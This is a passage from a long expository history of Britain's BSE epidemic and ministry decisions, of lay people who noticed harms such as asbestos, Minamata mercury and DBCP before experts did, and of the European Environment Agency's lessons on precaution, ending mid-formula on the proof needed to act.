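Many virologists thought Prusiner had named the prion before showing that it existed. They kept looking for a "slow virus", with good reason. Scrapie comes in distinct strains, each with its own incubation period and pattern of brain damage, and the strains stay the same when passed from mouse to mouse. In every other infection, strains differ because their genes differ. Then in 1985 researchers found that healthy animals carry the gene for PrP, which at first made the protein look like a product of the disease rather than its cause.

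When BSE appeared in 1986, Prusiner's proposal was four years old and most specialists doubted it. Opinion shifted in 1993, when Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich showed that mice without the PrP gene could not catch scrapie. Prusiner received a Nobel Prize in 1997. Researchers now explain the strains as different ways of folding the same protein chain.

### Carcasses in the feed

Rendering plants heat slaughterhouse waste to melt off the fat, then dry and grind the rest into meat and bone meal, a cheap source of protein. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, farmers had fed it to livestock since at least the beginning of the 20th century. When a cow with BSE was rendered, its brain tissue ended up in feed for many other cattle, some of which were later rendered too.

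The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for promoting farming and for protecting consumers. In December 1986 it required its scientists to keep information about the new disease strictly confidential, and during the first half of 1987 it restricted information even among government vets. It decided against requiring farmers to report cases, partly because the public might infer that meat or milk was dangerous. The government's chief medical officer first heard of BSE in March 1988.

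By December 1987 government scientists suspected meat and bone meal as the source. Eliminating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd and cost £12 billion to £15 billion, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out that much cheaper measures would have reduced the danger. About 1,200 visibly sick cattle were recorded in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and farmers sold most of them for human food. Buying and destroying them would have cost around £1.5 million. Officials recommended this in February 1988, but the minister, John MacGregor, refused. He asked where the savings to pay for it would come from, worried about exports, and noted that he had just rejected a similar argument by sugar beet growers for compensation.

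Policy changed that summer. An expert committee under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, insisted at its first meeting, on 20 June, that sick cattle no longer be used for food. The ministry also banned feed containing cattle and sheep remains, but only for cattle, sheep and other ruminants. Pigs and poultry ate most of the meal, and a wider ban would have deprived the renderers of their main market. According to Cleeland's *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, the ban started five weeks late so that feed companies could use up their stocks.

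Mills continued to make pig and cattle feed on the same equipment. Later experiments showed that a gram of infected brain, and sometimes much less, can infect a calf, so even traces of meal left in the equipment could infect cattle. In March 1991 vets found the first case in an animal born after the ban, and more than 40,000 others followed. Meanwhile, British renderers sold the meal abroad, and exports to the rest of the European Community doubled from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989.

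### What 200 years of scrapie could show

Southwood's committee reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared "remote". According to the government's summary in Hansard, the record of Parliament, this was because sheep in Britain had had scrapie for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. The committee added that the implications would be extremely serious if its conclusion was wrong, but ministers seldom repeated this warning. It also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle altogether, about a tenth of the eventual number.

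The evidence that scrapie did not cause CJD was fairly good, because researchers had looked for a link. CJD kills roughly one person in a million each year. If eating infected sheep caused it, it should be more common in Britain than in Australia and New Zealand, which have no scrapie, but the rates are about the same.

Applying this to BSE also meant assuming that cattle had caught the disease from sheep and that the agent had not changed on the way. Laboratories had given scrapie to goats, mice and monkeys, although Cleeland describes it as known not to pass to other species. Research published in 1987 showed that once a strain of scrapie had moved into a new species, nobody could predict which animals it would infect next. Even if BSE had come from sheep, the 200 years of experience were with the disease in sheep, not in cattle.

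Officials also relied on the lack of any human cases of BSE. The statement "There is no evidence that BSE infects people" was true in 1989 and still true in 1994. But a lack of cases is evidence of safety only if cases would probably have been noticed by then if BSE did infect people.

Suppose that in 1990 someone put the chance that BSE could infect people at 10%. The disease takes years to develop, so even if it could infect people, the chance that doctors would already have recognised a case might be only 2%. Finding no cases would then lower the 10% only to 9.8%. If the illness appeared within weeks and doctors were checking for it, their chance of recognising a case might be 90%, and finding none would lower the 10% to about 1%. The strength of the evidence from finding no cases therefore depends on how likely doctors were to have recognised one by then.

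In 1990 the government set up a unit to watch for unusual cases of CJD, as Southwood's committee had advised, and that unit found the human cases. The government did very little other monitoring. Nobody tested a random sample of slaughtered cattle for infection without symptoms until 1999, and that sample included only animals already barred from the food supply. The ministry kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which tracks new human diseases, out of BSE policy because its involvement might have suggested a danger to people. The ministry was also very reluctant to give infected brain tissue to American scientists.

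The most obvious experiment was to feed cattle scrapie-infected material and see whether they developed BSE. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, British researchers did not begin this experiment until 1996. American government scientists injected scrapie-infected material into the brains of calves and reported in 1994 that the calves fell ill, but that the damage to their brains did not look like BSE.

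### The offal ban and the cats

Cattle that were infected but not yet ill still went into food. Southwood's committee did not propose a ban on using the brain and spinal cord of all cattle in food, though these were the tissues most likely to carry the infection. Southwood explained in 1996 that "we felt it was a no-goer", because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals revolutionary.

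The ministry introduced such a ban in November 1989, after pet food makers told it they were about to remove the offal from their own products. By one estimate, people had by then eaten 30,000 cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period, counting only those slaughtered since mid-1988.

Officials chose the banned tissues partly because they were cheap and easy to remove. The ban left out the liver, which was valuable and probably less infectious, and all calves under six months, whose carcasses abattoirs did not normally split. It also allowed mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from the bones and which contained fragments of nerve tissue. Several of those the ministry consulted had warned of this danger, but the minutes of a meeting in September 1989 record that "it was agreed not to raise it". Many abattoir staff came to regard the rules as a formality.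 When inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995, they found 48% of abattoirs breaking the rules.

On 10 May 1990 vets confirmed a brain disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. Cats do not catch scrapie, so this was direct evidence that the new agent could infect animals that scrapie could not. Later that month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras, according to *The BSE Inquiry* in the London Review of Books. The government's advisers also told it in May that nobody could rule out a risk to people. On 7 June Gummer told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

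In September 1990 a laboratory succeeded in infecting a pig, and the next day the government banned the offal from all animal feed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the reassurances made even cheap precautions difficult. In February 1990 the officers who enforced hygiene in slaughterhouses had asked for a rule requiring workers to cut the meat from a head before splitting the skull. Ministers were inclined to agree, but civil servants persuaded them that a new rule would lead to demands about spinal cords, and then about nerves that nobody could remove.

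Stephen Churchill, the first known victim of the new human disease, died in May 1995 at the age of 19. Ordinary CJD mostly affects people in their sixties and kills them within a few months. The patients of 1995 and 1996 were far younger, lived for about a year after falling ill, and had unusual deposits of PrP in their brains. The disease was first linked to BSE because it had appeared in the country with nearly all the BSE cases, about ten years after the cattle disease. In 1997 Moira Bruce and her colleagues in Edinburgh reported that brain tissue from these patients and from cattle with BSE produced the same incubation periods and damage in mice, while tissue from patients with ordinary CJD did not.

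### Excluded by theory, or considered and discounted?

One explanation for the disaster is that accepted biology did not allow for an infectious protein. People expected rendering to make carcasses safe. The slow-virus theory also favoured scrapie as the source, because a virus must come from an existing infection and sheep were the obvious candidate, whereas a protein can misfold by chance in a single cow. Cleeland notes that a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that BSE probably came from a novel source in the early 1970s.

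But people could see the danger without accepting Prusiner's theory, because the accepted theory, though wrong about the agent's chemistry, did not exclude the harm. In the 1930s a sheep vaccine made from sheep's brains gave scrapie to more than a thousand animals, although its makers had treated it with formaldehyde, which kills viruses. In the 1960s Carleton Gajdusek's team infected chimpanzees with kuru, and American vets described a scrapie-like disease on mink farms and blamed the feed. Together, these findings showed that such agents were hard to destroy, could cross between species and could spread in food, whatever they were made of.

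Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that officials considered the danger to people and discounted it, and the documents support them. Ministry vets recognised the possible danger as soon as they diagnosed the disease in 1986. Early in 1988 a senior official wrote that there was no evidence people could be infected, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In May 1988 a meeting attended by senior government advisers concluded that BSE might pass to people.

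Their evidence that the epidemic itself was preventable is weaker. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture barred sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, from food and feed, partly because of a possible link with CJD. Britain did not do the same. A similar British rule would have prevented BSE only if the disease came from sheep, which now looks unlikely. In 1979 a royal commission called for minimum standards for rendering, but the next government dropped the plan. Those standards were aimed at ordinary germs, and no rendering method then in use fully destroyed prions.

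The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) is less critical of the government. It finds that most of those responsible "emerge with credit", that the measures were sensible though sometimes late and badly enforced, and that the ministry did not favour farmers over consumers. It also finds that the government believed the risk was remote and so did not lie, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reply that the inquiry's own evidence contradicts the finding about farmers.

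The two critics seem to be right on that point about particular decisions, such as MacGregor's refusal and the limits of the feed ban, where officials cited costs to industry or exports. It is harder to judge whether this amounted to a policy, because the critics selected their documents from a very large archive. On honesty, the inquiry's defence applies to the word "remote" but not to "perfectly safe", which ministers' own advisers had told them they could not claim.

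| Harm from carcasses in feed | Wide use | First stated | Good evidence | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain disease in cattle | early 20th century | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 in part, 1996 in full |
| Brain disease in people | early 20th century | 1986 | 1996 | 1989 in part, 1996 in full |

These dates show almost no neglect of the human disease, because soon after the evidence arrived the government banned the sale of meat from cattle over 30 months old and the feeding of meat and bone meal to any farm animal. But nearly all the avoidable exposure happened between 1986 and 1996, while the harm was uncertain. Those years count as excusable under the test, which is too generous here because ministers could have bought and destroyed the sick cattle for a trivial sum without knowing whether BSE infected people.

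### The toll and the silent carriers

Vets confirmed BSE in about 180,000 British cattle, including about 37,000 in 1992, the peak year. Many more were infected, but farmers slaughtered them before they fell ill. Cleeland reports that the government killed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution and that the disease reached at least 28 other countries. In 1998, officials expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis by 2001.

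Early forecasts of human deaths ranged widely because nobody knew the incubation period. In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be only another 100 cases, or as many as a million. The BSE Inquiry counted more than 80 people dead or dying by October 2000, a figure consistent with very different final totals. Suppose, to simplify, that all the victims were infected in 1990. If the disease takes 12 years on average to appear, with a standard deviation of 3, a quarter of them would have fallen ill by 2000, and the final total would be about 320. If it takes 30 years, with a standard deviation of 7, only one in 470 would have fallen ill by then, and the total would be about 37,000.

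British deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the total reached 178 in 2016. Just over 50 people have died in other countries. This is near the low end of the early forecasts, but it does not show that the danger was small. Millions of people ate infected beef. Nobody in 1989 could have known that so few of them would fall ill, and the reason is still unknown.

Some people may carry the infection without symptoms. Researchers tested 32,441 appendixes removed between 2000 and 2012 and found abnormal PrP in 16, or about one in 2,000. Across the British population, that would mean some 30,000 carriers. An earlier survey of 63,000 tonsils had found no clear case. The researchers then tested appendixes from people who should not have been exposed, because they had the operation before 1980 or were born after 1995, and found 7 positives in 29,516. Either people were exposed for longer than previously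 thought, or some of the abnormal protein is unrelated to BSE.

Almost every patient tested so far inherited the same version of the PrP gene from both parents, as about 40% of British people do. The patient who died in 2016 had two different versions. In kuru, people with two versions can fall ill more than 50 years after infection, so later cases remain possible. Three people have also died after blood transfusions from donors who seemed healthy at the time. For more than twenty years, until 2022, the United States turned away blood donors who had spent long periods in Britain during the epidemic.

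## Workers, fishermen and neighbours who noticed first

Workers in British slaughterhouses must have known that their plants were breaking the offal rules while government vets reported that all was well. In several other cases, people without scientific training also noticed something wrong before researchers did. Lay knowledge is what workers, users and neighbours of a technology know from experience rather than professional training. It might seem the best hope of catching an effect no one has thought of, since experts don't know to look for it.

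### The people closest to the harm

Montague Murray told the British inquiry of 1906 about an asbestos patient who had come to his hospital in 1899, aged 33. The man had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years, the first ten in the carding room, which he called the riskiest part of the factory. According to Murray's account, which Gee and Greenberg quote, the man said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in that room when he joined, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray told the inquiry that he had only the man's word for this, and nobody checked it.

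The man's claim that all nine of his workmates had died was worth checking, even for someone who knew nothing about asbestos. If one in ten young adults would have died within fourteen years anyway, the chance that all nine would die was one in a billion. The man may have misremembered, and tuberculosis could have spread from one worker to the next. But an inspector with the factory's wage books and the local death records could probably have settled the matter in a few weeks.

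The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume has a chapter on Minamata, a fishing town in southern Japan. A chemical factory owned by Chisso discharged methylmercury there, which builds up in fish and damages the brain. Fishing families ate the fish and gave the scraps to their cats, which were the first known victims. By 1954 the cats were convulsing and falling into the sea. That August a local newspaper reported that one hamlet had lost nearly all of its hundred or so cats and that residents wanted help controlling the mice. Doctors reported the first human patients in May 1956.

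Workers who talk to each other can notice even a harm that has no symptoms. In 1977 men making the pesticide DBCP at a factory in Lathrop, California, realised that few of them had recently fathered children. They asked for tests, which found that many had few sperm or none. Researchers had reported in 1961 that DBCP shrank the testicles of rats, so this was institutional ignorance. The women whom DES had made infertile could not compare experiences, because they lived far apart and did not know what they had in common.

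### What happens when the inspector leaves

People who work with a technology can see when it isn't being used the way officials often assume it is. British slaughterhouses had to dye the banned cattle offal so that nobody could slip it into food or feed. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Monitoring and Enforcement of the SBO Regulations* (1999), a summary of vets' visits in March 1995 listed faults at only 10 of 348 slaughterhouses. On 28 April a rendering company that processed 60 to 70% of the country's banned offal told the ministry that almost all of it was arriving undyed.

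One official suspected that plants changed their practices once the vets had left. The ministry ordered unannounced visits, and by 4 July it had found "widespread and flagrant infringement". A new dye, compulsory since 1 April, explained some of the failures, but not why some plants used no dye at all. The inspectors reported no banned offal going directly into human food, but they suspected that brain and spinal cord had gone into animal feed.

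This warning came from the next company in the chain, not from slaughterhouse workers. Many plant operators believed BSE affected only cattle, and they resented the cost of the rules. A worker who complained would have been reporting his own employer, and perhaps himself. Peter Carrigan, a consultant to the meat industry, was freer to speak. In June 1995 he wrote to the chief vet that people "have cheated, and will continue to do so". An official privately thought he had a good point, but chose a reply that would "minimise the chance of him coming back". Farmers Weekly's *MAFF failed to police abattoirs* (1998) quotes Carrigan as telling the inquiry that the rules "might not have existed at all".

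Residents also saw what DDT did outside the test plots. In the summer of 1957, planes sprayed DDT along the Massachusetts coast to kill mosquitoes, and Olga Owens Huckins found songbirds dead at her private bird sanctuary. She described them in a letter to the *Boston Herald* in January 1958 and wrote to Rachel Carson, who later credited her with prompting *Silent Spring*. Biologists had known since 1945 that heavy spraying could kill birds, and Huckins showed that this was happening in ordinary use.

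### Effects on nobody's list

A safety test starts with a substance and checks for effects that the test's designers have listed. The European Environment Agency calls this prospective assessment. It calls an inquiry "retrospective" when it starts with an observed harm and works back to a cause. Workers and neighbours start from the harm, so they can notice an effect that no specialist has thought of.

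The oyster growers of Arcachon Bay could see that their stock was failing without knowing anything about TBT. In the summer of 1976 the oysters spawned normally, but few of the larvae survived, and the failures continued into the 1980s. Many adult oysters grew deformed shells, some almost ball-shaped, and nobody would buy them. The harvest fell from at least 10,000 tonnes a year to 3,000 in 1981. Santillo and colleagues report that France banned TBT paint on small boats before chemists had produced a reliable survey of TBT in the bay.

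People pay the most attention to what they depend on for a living. By 1970 imposex had appeared in a snail that preys on Arcachon's oysters, and the snail soon almost vanished from the bay. Santillo and colleagues think this loss alone would have prompted little action, because the oyster growers regarded the snail as a pest.

Amateur naturalists have no such stake, and two of their observations came close to identifying an effect of DDT that no one had yet thought of. Charles Broley, a retired bank manager, had ringed young bald eagles in Florida since 1939, and in 1952 he reported that he was finding fewer and fewer of them. In 1957 only 7 of the 43 occupied nests he checked produced any young, and in 1958 he blamed DDT for making the eagles sterile. Gilbertson, in *The precautionary principle and early warnings of chemical contamination*, adds that naturalists visiting an island in Lake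 Ontario in 1963 found two soft-shelled eggs in a cormorant's nest. This was four years before Ratcliffe published his measurements of eggshells.

Broley was wrong about sterility, since the main problem was the eggshells. But if the effect is described as failed breeding, then Broley, an amateur, was the first to report it, in 1958 rather than 1967. So lay people can notice an effect that experts have not conceived of, provided it is visible to someone who watches the same thing for years.

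### From noticing to explaining

Noticing that something is wrong is different from knowing why. The table gives the time between the two.

| Who noticed | What they noticed | When | When others established the cause or confirmed the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos worker | Nine workmates dead | by 1899 | 1930 |
| Charles Broley | Eagles failing to breed | by 1952 | about 1970 |
| Minamata fishing families | Convulsing cats | by 1954 | 1959 |
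| Arcachon oyster growers | Larvae dying | 1976 | early 1980s |
| DBCP workers | Few children | 1977 | 1977 |
| Love Canal residents | Frequent illness | 1978 | still disputed |
| Rendering company | Undyed offal | April 1995 | July 1995 |

Confirmation was quick when somebody only had to check a fact, such as a sperm count or the colour of the offal, but took years when the cause was unknown. At Minamata, doctors first suspected an infection, and neighbours shunned the sick families. A university team identified organic mercury in 1959, but the Japanese government did not accept this until 1968. When attempts to farm Pacific oysters failed in Britain, people blamed fine sediment until researchers linked the failures to TBT in 1983. The asbestos case was an exception, because the worker had already named the room where the danger was and the 31-year delay occurred because nobody followed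 this up.

Love Canal shows that people can correctly report a hazard without settling what harm it did. In the 1940s and 1950s a chemical company dumped about 20,000 tons of toxic waste in a disused canal in Niagara Falls, New York. A housing development later went up beside it. In the spring of 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began investigating her neighbours' illnesses. Irish Environment's *Love Canal* describes chemicals coming through basement walls, and the authorities evacuated more than 230 families that August. But according to Gilbertson, officials insisted that the chemicals had not caused the miscarriages, birth defects and cancers that residents reported. Gibbs and her neighbours campaigned for two more years before President Carter declared an emergency in October 1980 and 900 families were moved.

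The residents were right that poisons were leaking into their homes, which was reason enough to move them, but they may have been only partly right about the illnesses. New York's health department followed about 6,000 former residents and reported in 2008 that their overall cancer rate was no higher than elsewhere, though their children had more birth defects than expected.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

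Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, made the best-known academic argument for lay knowledge in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He studied sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain had deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* reports that lamb from these hills contained 50% more caesium than the official limit. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for three weeks. Restrictions across the United Kingdom affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

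Government scientists expected the problem to pass quickly. Sheep excrete caesium within weeks, and in the lowland soils the scientists knew best, clay traps it before plants can take it up. But the Cumbrian hills are largely acid peat with little clay, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it. Waldman's *The Physicist and the Shepherd* recounts that the farmers, who knew no nuclear physics, predicted that the problem would last for years. The last controls in England and Wales ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident, according to the Food Standards Agency.

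Wynne describes other occasions when the farmers knew better. In one trial, researchers spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would trap the caesium, and grazed sheep on them. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, and the researchers later abandoned the trial for that reason.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast. Scientists replied that the mixture of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in two years and caesium-137 in thirty, so a high proportion of caesium-134 indicates recent fallout. But later measurements indicated that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from weapons tests and older releases from Sellafield.

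Wynne concluded that whether people accept scientific advice depends on how far they trust the institutions behind it. In Wynne's account, the farmers distrusted the scientists because they had watched officials make confident statements and then withdraw them, not because they misunderstood science. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

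Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected in 2002 that the farmers were uncertified experts on sheep and hill pasture rather than lay people, so their success does not show that the general public has useful knowledge. This seems right, and it makes Wynne's practical advice easier to follow, because officials can find out who has worked with something for years. Government instruments found the caesium, and the farmers corrected scientists' expectations of how it would behave, so the case shows nothing about detecting a new hazard.

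Officials may have repeated the mistake during the 2001 foot and mouth outbreak. *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* includes a 2002 account from a Cumbrian who worked in agriculture, who said that helicopters had searched for half a million missing sheep. By this account, officials had compared a May count with figures from an earlier June, when far more animals are on the hills.

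### Healthy pensioners and chance clusters

Direct experience can also mislead. When David Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about former colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the dust and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", an error that Lucy Deane described in 1898. If dust kills 30 of every 100 workers before they retire, the other 70 can still come to the party. Doctors can make the same mistake. In 1952, reports of vigorous Canadian asbestos miners over 70 reassured J. F. Knox, the Turner Brothers company doctor. Murray's patient had avoided the error by counting how many of the people in his workroom when he started were still alive.

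People can also see a pattern where there is only chance. Suppose that neighbourhoods average one case of some cancer every ten years. By luck alone, about 2% of them will have four or more cases in a given decade. In a country with 10,000 neighbourhoods, residents of about 190 would see an alarming cluster with no local cause. Their counts would be correct, but they would not see all the other neighbourhoods where nothing unusual had happened.

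A cluster is much better evidence when the disease is very rare. If a neighbourhood expects only 0.01 cases in ten years, the probability of three or more cases is about one in 6 million, so such a cluster is unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in the country. This is why a few patients were enough to raise suspicion about thalidomide, DES and blue asbestos.

Most clusters that worry people involve more common diseases. In 2012 Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 investigations of suspected cancer clusters in the United States, which covered 567 suspected increases in specific types of cancer. The investigators confirmed 72 of the increases, and only one investigation found a clear cause, asbestos in shipyards. Many of the other investigations involved too few people to detect a moderate risk, so they do not prove that the residents were wrong. But a cluster report alone is weak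 evidence of a local cause.

People cannot detect some harms with their unaided senses. Nobody could have felt the ozone layer thinning, and a skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light looks like any other. Harms that are common, delayed and scattered, such as the infertility caused by DES, are nearly as hard to notice.

### Registers, reports and protection

A case register records every case of a disease in a region, which makes it possible to work out how many cases to expect. Without that number, nobody can tell whether four cases among neighbours is unusual. After thalidomide, many countries set up registers of birth defects for this purpose.

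Adverse-event reporting collects suspected harms from particular products. Britain began its Yellow Card scheme for medicines in 1964, at first for doctors, and opened it to patients across the country in 2005. Analysts compare the share of a drug's reports that mention an effect with the share for all other drugs. If 10 of 200 reports on a drug mention limb defects (5%), compared with 100 of 100,000 reports on other drugs (0.1%), the ratio is 50. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 deserves attention if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

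A computer can calculate this ratio for every combination of drug and effect, so nobody has to think of the effect beforehand. But somebody still has to suspect the drug and report it. A woman who developed cancer at 20 was unlikely to report a medicine her mother took before she was born.

People who report a harm also need protection from those their reports embarrass. In 1959 Chisso's own doctor, Hajime Hosokawa, fed factory waste to a cat, which developed Minamata disease. The company stopped his experiments, and he did not testify about them until 1970. After parts of *Silent Spring* appeared in a magazine, a pesticide manufacturer threatened Carson's publisher with legal action, as Gilbertson recounts.

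A 2019 European Union directive forbids employers from punishing workers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as public health and the environment. It would help a slaughterhouse worker who reported undyed offal, but it might not help someone who noticed an effect nobody had foreseen, since there may be no law against it yet. Britain's 1998 act is broader because it also covers workers who reasonably believe that something is endangering people's health or the environment.

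Neighbours have no employer to fear, but they often lack technical help. In 1981 Gibbs founded an organisation to provide that help, and it had helped more than 8,000 local groups by the time Gilbertson wrote.

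## What the European Environment Agency concluded, 2001–2013

Registers, reporting schemes and laws protecting whistleblowers help once somebody has noticed a harm. The European Environment Agency also wanted governments to act before anyone knows what the harm will be. Its editors drew twelve lessons from the 2001 cases. The table groups them by purpose and keeps their original numbers.

| Purpose | Lessons |
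|---|---|
| Accept that some effects are unknown | 1. Respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty |
| Find out more | 2. Monitor health and the environment for the long term; 3. Look for blind spots in the science; 4. Help separate disciplines learn from each other; 8. Use lay knowledge as well as expertise |
| Judge the technology as people will really use it | 5. Allow for real-world conditions; 6. Check the claimed benefits as well as the risks; 7. Compare alternatives and keep technologies diverse; 9. Take account of different groups' values |
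| Decide independently and in time | 10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties; 11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and action; 12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing endlessly |

Most of these lessons deal with knowledge that somebody already has or could easily get. Applying lesson 6 would have stopped doctors from prescribing DES in pregnancy in 1953, when a trial showed that it did not work. Radiation experts adopted a similar rule in the 1950s, asking that every use have a benefit that justified it, after people had used radioactive materials and X-rays to treat ringworm, remove hair and fit shoes. Such a rule also gives some protection against unknown harms, because it removes exposures that benefit nobody.

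The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*, the final chapter of the 2001 volume, uses the word "precaution" only for action under ignorance. It suggests treating certain properties of a substance as "predictors" of harm, gathering information as widely as possible, and avoiding dependence on a single technology.

### How long a mistake would last

The editors saw the same warning signs in CFCs, PCBs and MTBE: novelty, persistence and the ability to spread everywhere. MTBE is a petrol additive that leaked from filling-station tanks and spoiled the taste of groundwater. Bioaccumulation is another warning sign, as is anything else that makes an action hard to reverse.

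None of these properties makes harm likely. Glass lasts for thousands of years and hurts hardly anyone. But the more persistent a substance is, the more of it will be around if it turns out to be harmful. Suppose industry releases 100 tonnes of a chemical every year, discovers after 40 years that it is dangerous, and stops at once.

| Time for half the chemical to break down | In the environment after 40 years | Ten years after releases stop |
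|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 tonnes | almost none |
| 30 years | 2,600 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |
| It never breaks down | 4,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |

People can correct a mistake with the first chemical within a year, but with the third they can only stop making it worse. A regulator can work this out without knowing what the harm might be.

### Testing the properties on the eight cases

The next table shows what people knew, or could easily have found out, before they discovered the decisive harm. The last column covers another clue the editors suggested, that a substance with one known harm may have others that are less obvious.

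| Case | Persistent | Spreads widely | Builds up in the body | A different harm already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PCBs | Yes | Yes, from open uses and leaks | Likely | Skin and liver disease |
| DDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deaths of fish |
| Asbestos | Yes | Locally | Fibres stay in the lungs | Asbestosis |
| TBT | Thought not to be | Yes | Not foreseen | Poisonous by design |
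| BSE | Similar agents were | Yes, in feed | Yes, as the agent multiplies | Only ordinary germs in feed |
| Thalidomide | No | No | No | Nerve damage |
| DES | No | No | No | Cancer in laboratory animals |

DDT and PCBs are the clearest successes. Buyers wanted both because they lasted. Toxicologists already knew that DDT collects in fat, and paints and copy paper spread PCBs well beyond sealed equipment. A few kilograms of CFCs in a sealed refrigerator would have worried nobody in 1930. The warning became much stronger after the war, when manufacturers put CFCs into aerosol cans, because all of that gas ends up in the air.

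Asbestos is harder to score because it occurs naturally and its persistence does not distinguish it from other minerals, such as sand. A screen that flagged every mineral would be useless. The property that mattered was that asbestos fibres stay in the lungs, which doctors could see in autopsies early in the twentieth century. A useful screen would have flagged asbestos only if it had covered persistence inside the body.

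TBT would have passed a persistence test when it came into use, because people assumed it broke down quickly in the sea. The European Environment Agency says researchers soon found it lasted longer, but regulators were slow to respond. A persistence test therefore depends on good measurements under real conditions. TBT's other properties should have caused concern anyway, since the paint released a poison into open water for years.

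A screen designed for new chemicals would have missed BSE, because farmers had used meat and bone meal for decades. Yet vets knew from the scrapie vaccine accident of the 1930s that this kind of agent could survive harsh treatment, and feeding cattle to cattle gave it a way back into the herd. Asking whether a process consumes its own waste would have revealed the danger, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight. The editors note that many people were revolted to learn what cattle ate, and that acting on that revulsion would have limited the epidemic.

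Screening for these properties would not identify thalidomide or DES. Half of a dose of thalidomide leaves the blood within about seven hours, but one tablet taken at the wrong time in pregnancy can injure a child for life. To catch these two cases, a regulator would have to ask who takes the substance and at what stage of life.

The clue in the last column, quick and obvious harm, works better here. The editors observe that such harms came before slower ones with benzene, radiation, asbestos, TBT and PCBs. Thalidomide and DES fit the same pattern. But CFCs showed no such early harm, and almost every effective medicine has some known side effect. The clue therefore justifies more tests, but it is too common to justify a ban. Novelty is an even weaker clue, since every new product is novel.

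### Watching for nothing in particular

Researchers looking for an effect that nobody has identified have to measure things that many different causes would disturb. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which closes the 2013 volume, recommends long-term monitoring of "surprise sensitive" subjects, such as bees, amphibians, invertebrates and foetuses.

Old collections can serve the same purpose. Museums had kept the eggshells that Ratcliffe measured, a laboratory in Plymouth had preserved dog whelks from the 1930s, and the London Hospital had stored tumours since 1917. None of the people who collected these specimens knew what later researchers would use them for. The ozone record at Halley Bay was also part of general research. The agency's editors credited that research with discovering the ozone hole, but thought that finding it largely by luck reflected poorly on the monitoring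 that was supposed to detect such things.

Monitoring can also give false reassurance, because small surveys miss real changes. Suppose a snail population falls by 10%, and counts at individual sites typically vary by 30% of the average. A survey of ten sites before the fall and ten after would detect the change only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 140 sites before and 140 after. The editors complain that governments have spent a great deal on research cruises that took too few samples to find anything.

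### Keeping several technologies in use

Asbestos, CFCs and PCBs each came close to a world monopoly in their main uses, so when the harm appeared, it was worldwide and users had no ready alternative. The European Environment Agency adds that their prices did not include the damage they caused, which kept better substitutes off the market.

Relying on many technologies instead of one replaces a rare disaster with more frequent, smaller ones. Suppose each technology has a 10% chance of a serious hidden harm. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed. If ten unrelated technologies share the market equally, the average number of people exposed to a harmful one stays the same. The chance that at least one of the ten is harmful rises to 65%, but the harm probably affects only a tenth of users, who can switch to the other nine. Diversity also makes harms harder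 to notice because each affects fewer people, a drawback the editors do not discuss.

The model also assumes that the technologies fail independently, but substitutes often don't. Some of the first replacements for asbestos were minerals with fibres of a similar size, and they turned out to carry similar but much lower risks.

### How much proof to require

The editors place two levels of proof between the scientific suspicion that lets a Swedish regulator act and the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court needs. The lower is the "reasonable grounds for concern" in the European Commission's policy on precaution. The higher is the balance of evidence, which the UN's climate panel used in 1995 and 2001. The Swedish law also requires manufacturers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest level.

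According to the European Environment Agency, the right level depends on the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the cost of being wrong in either direction. In its simplest form, this is a calculation. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *H* is the damage that a precaution would prevent and *C* is what the precaution costs, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

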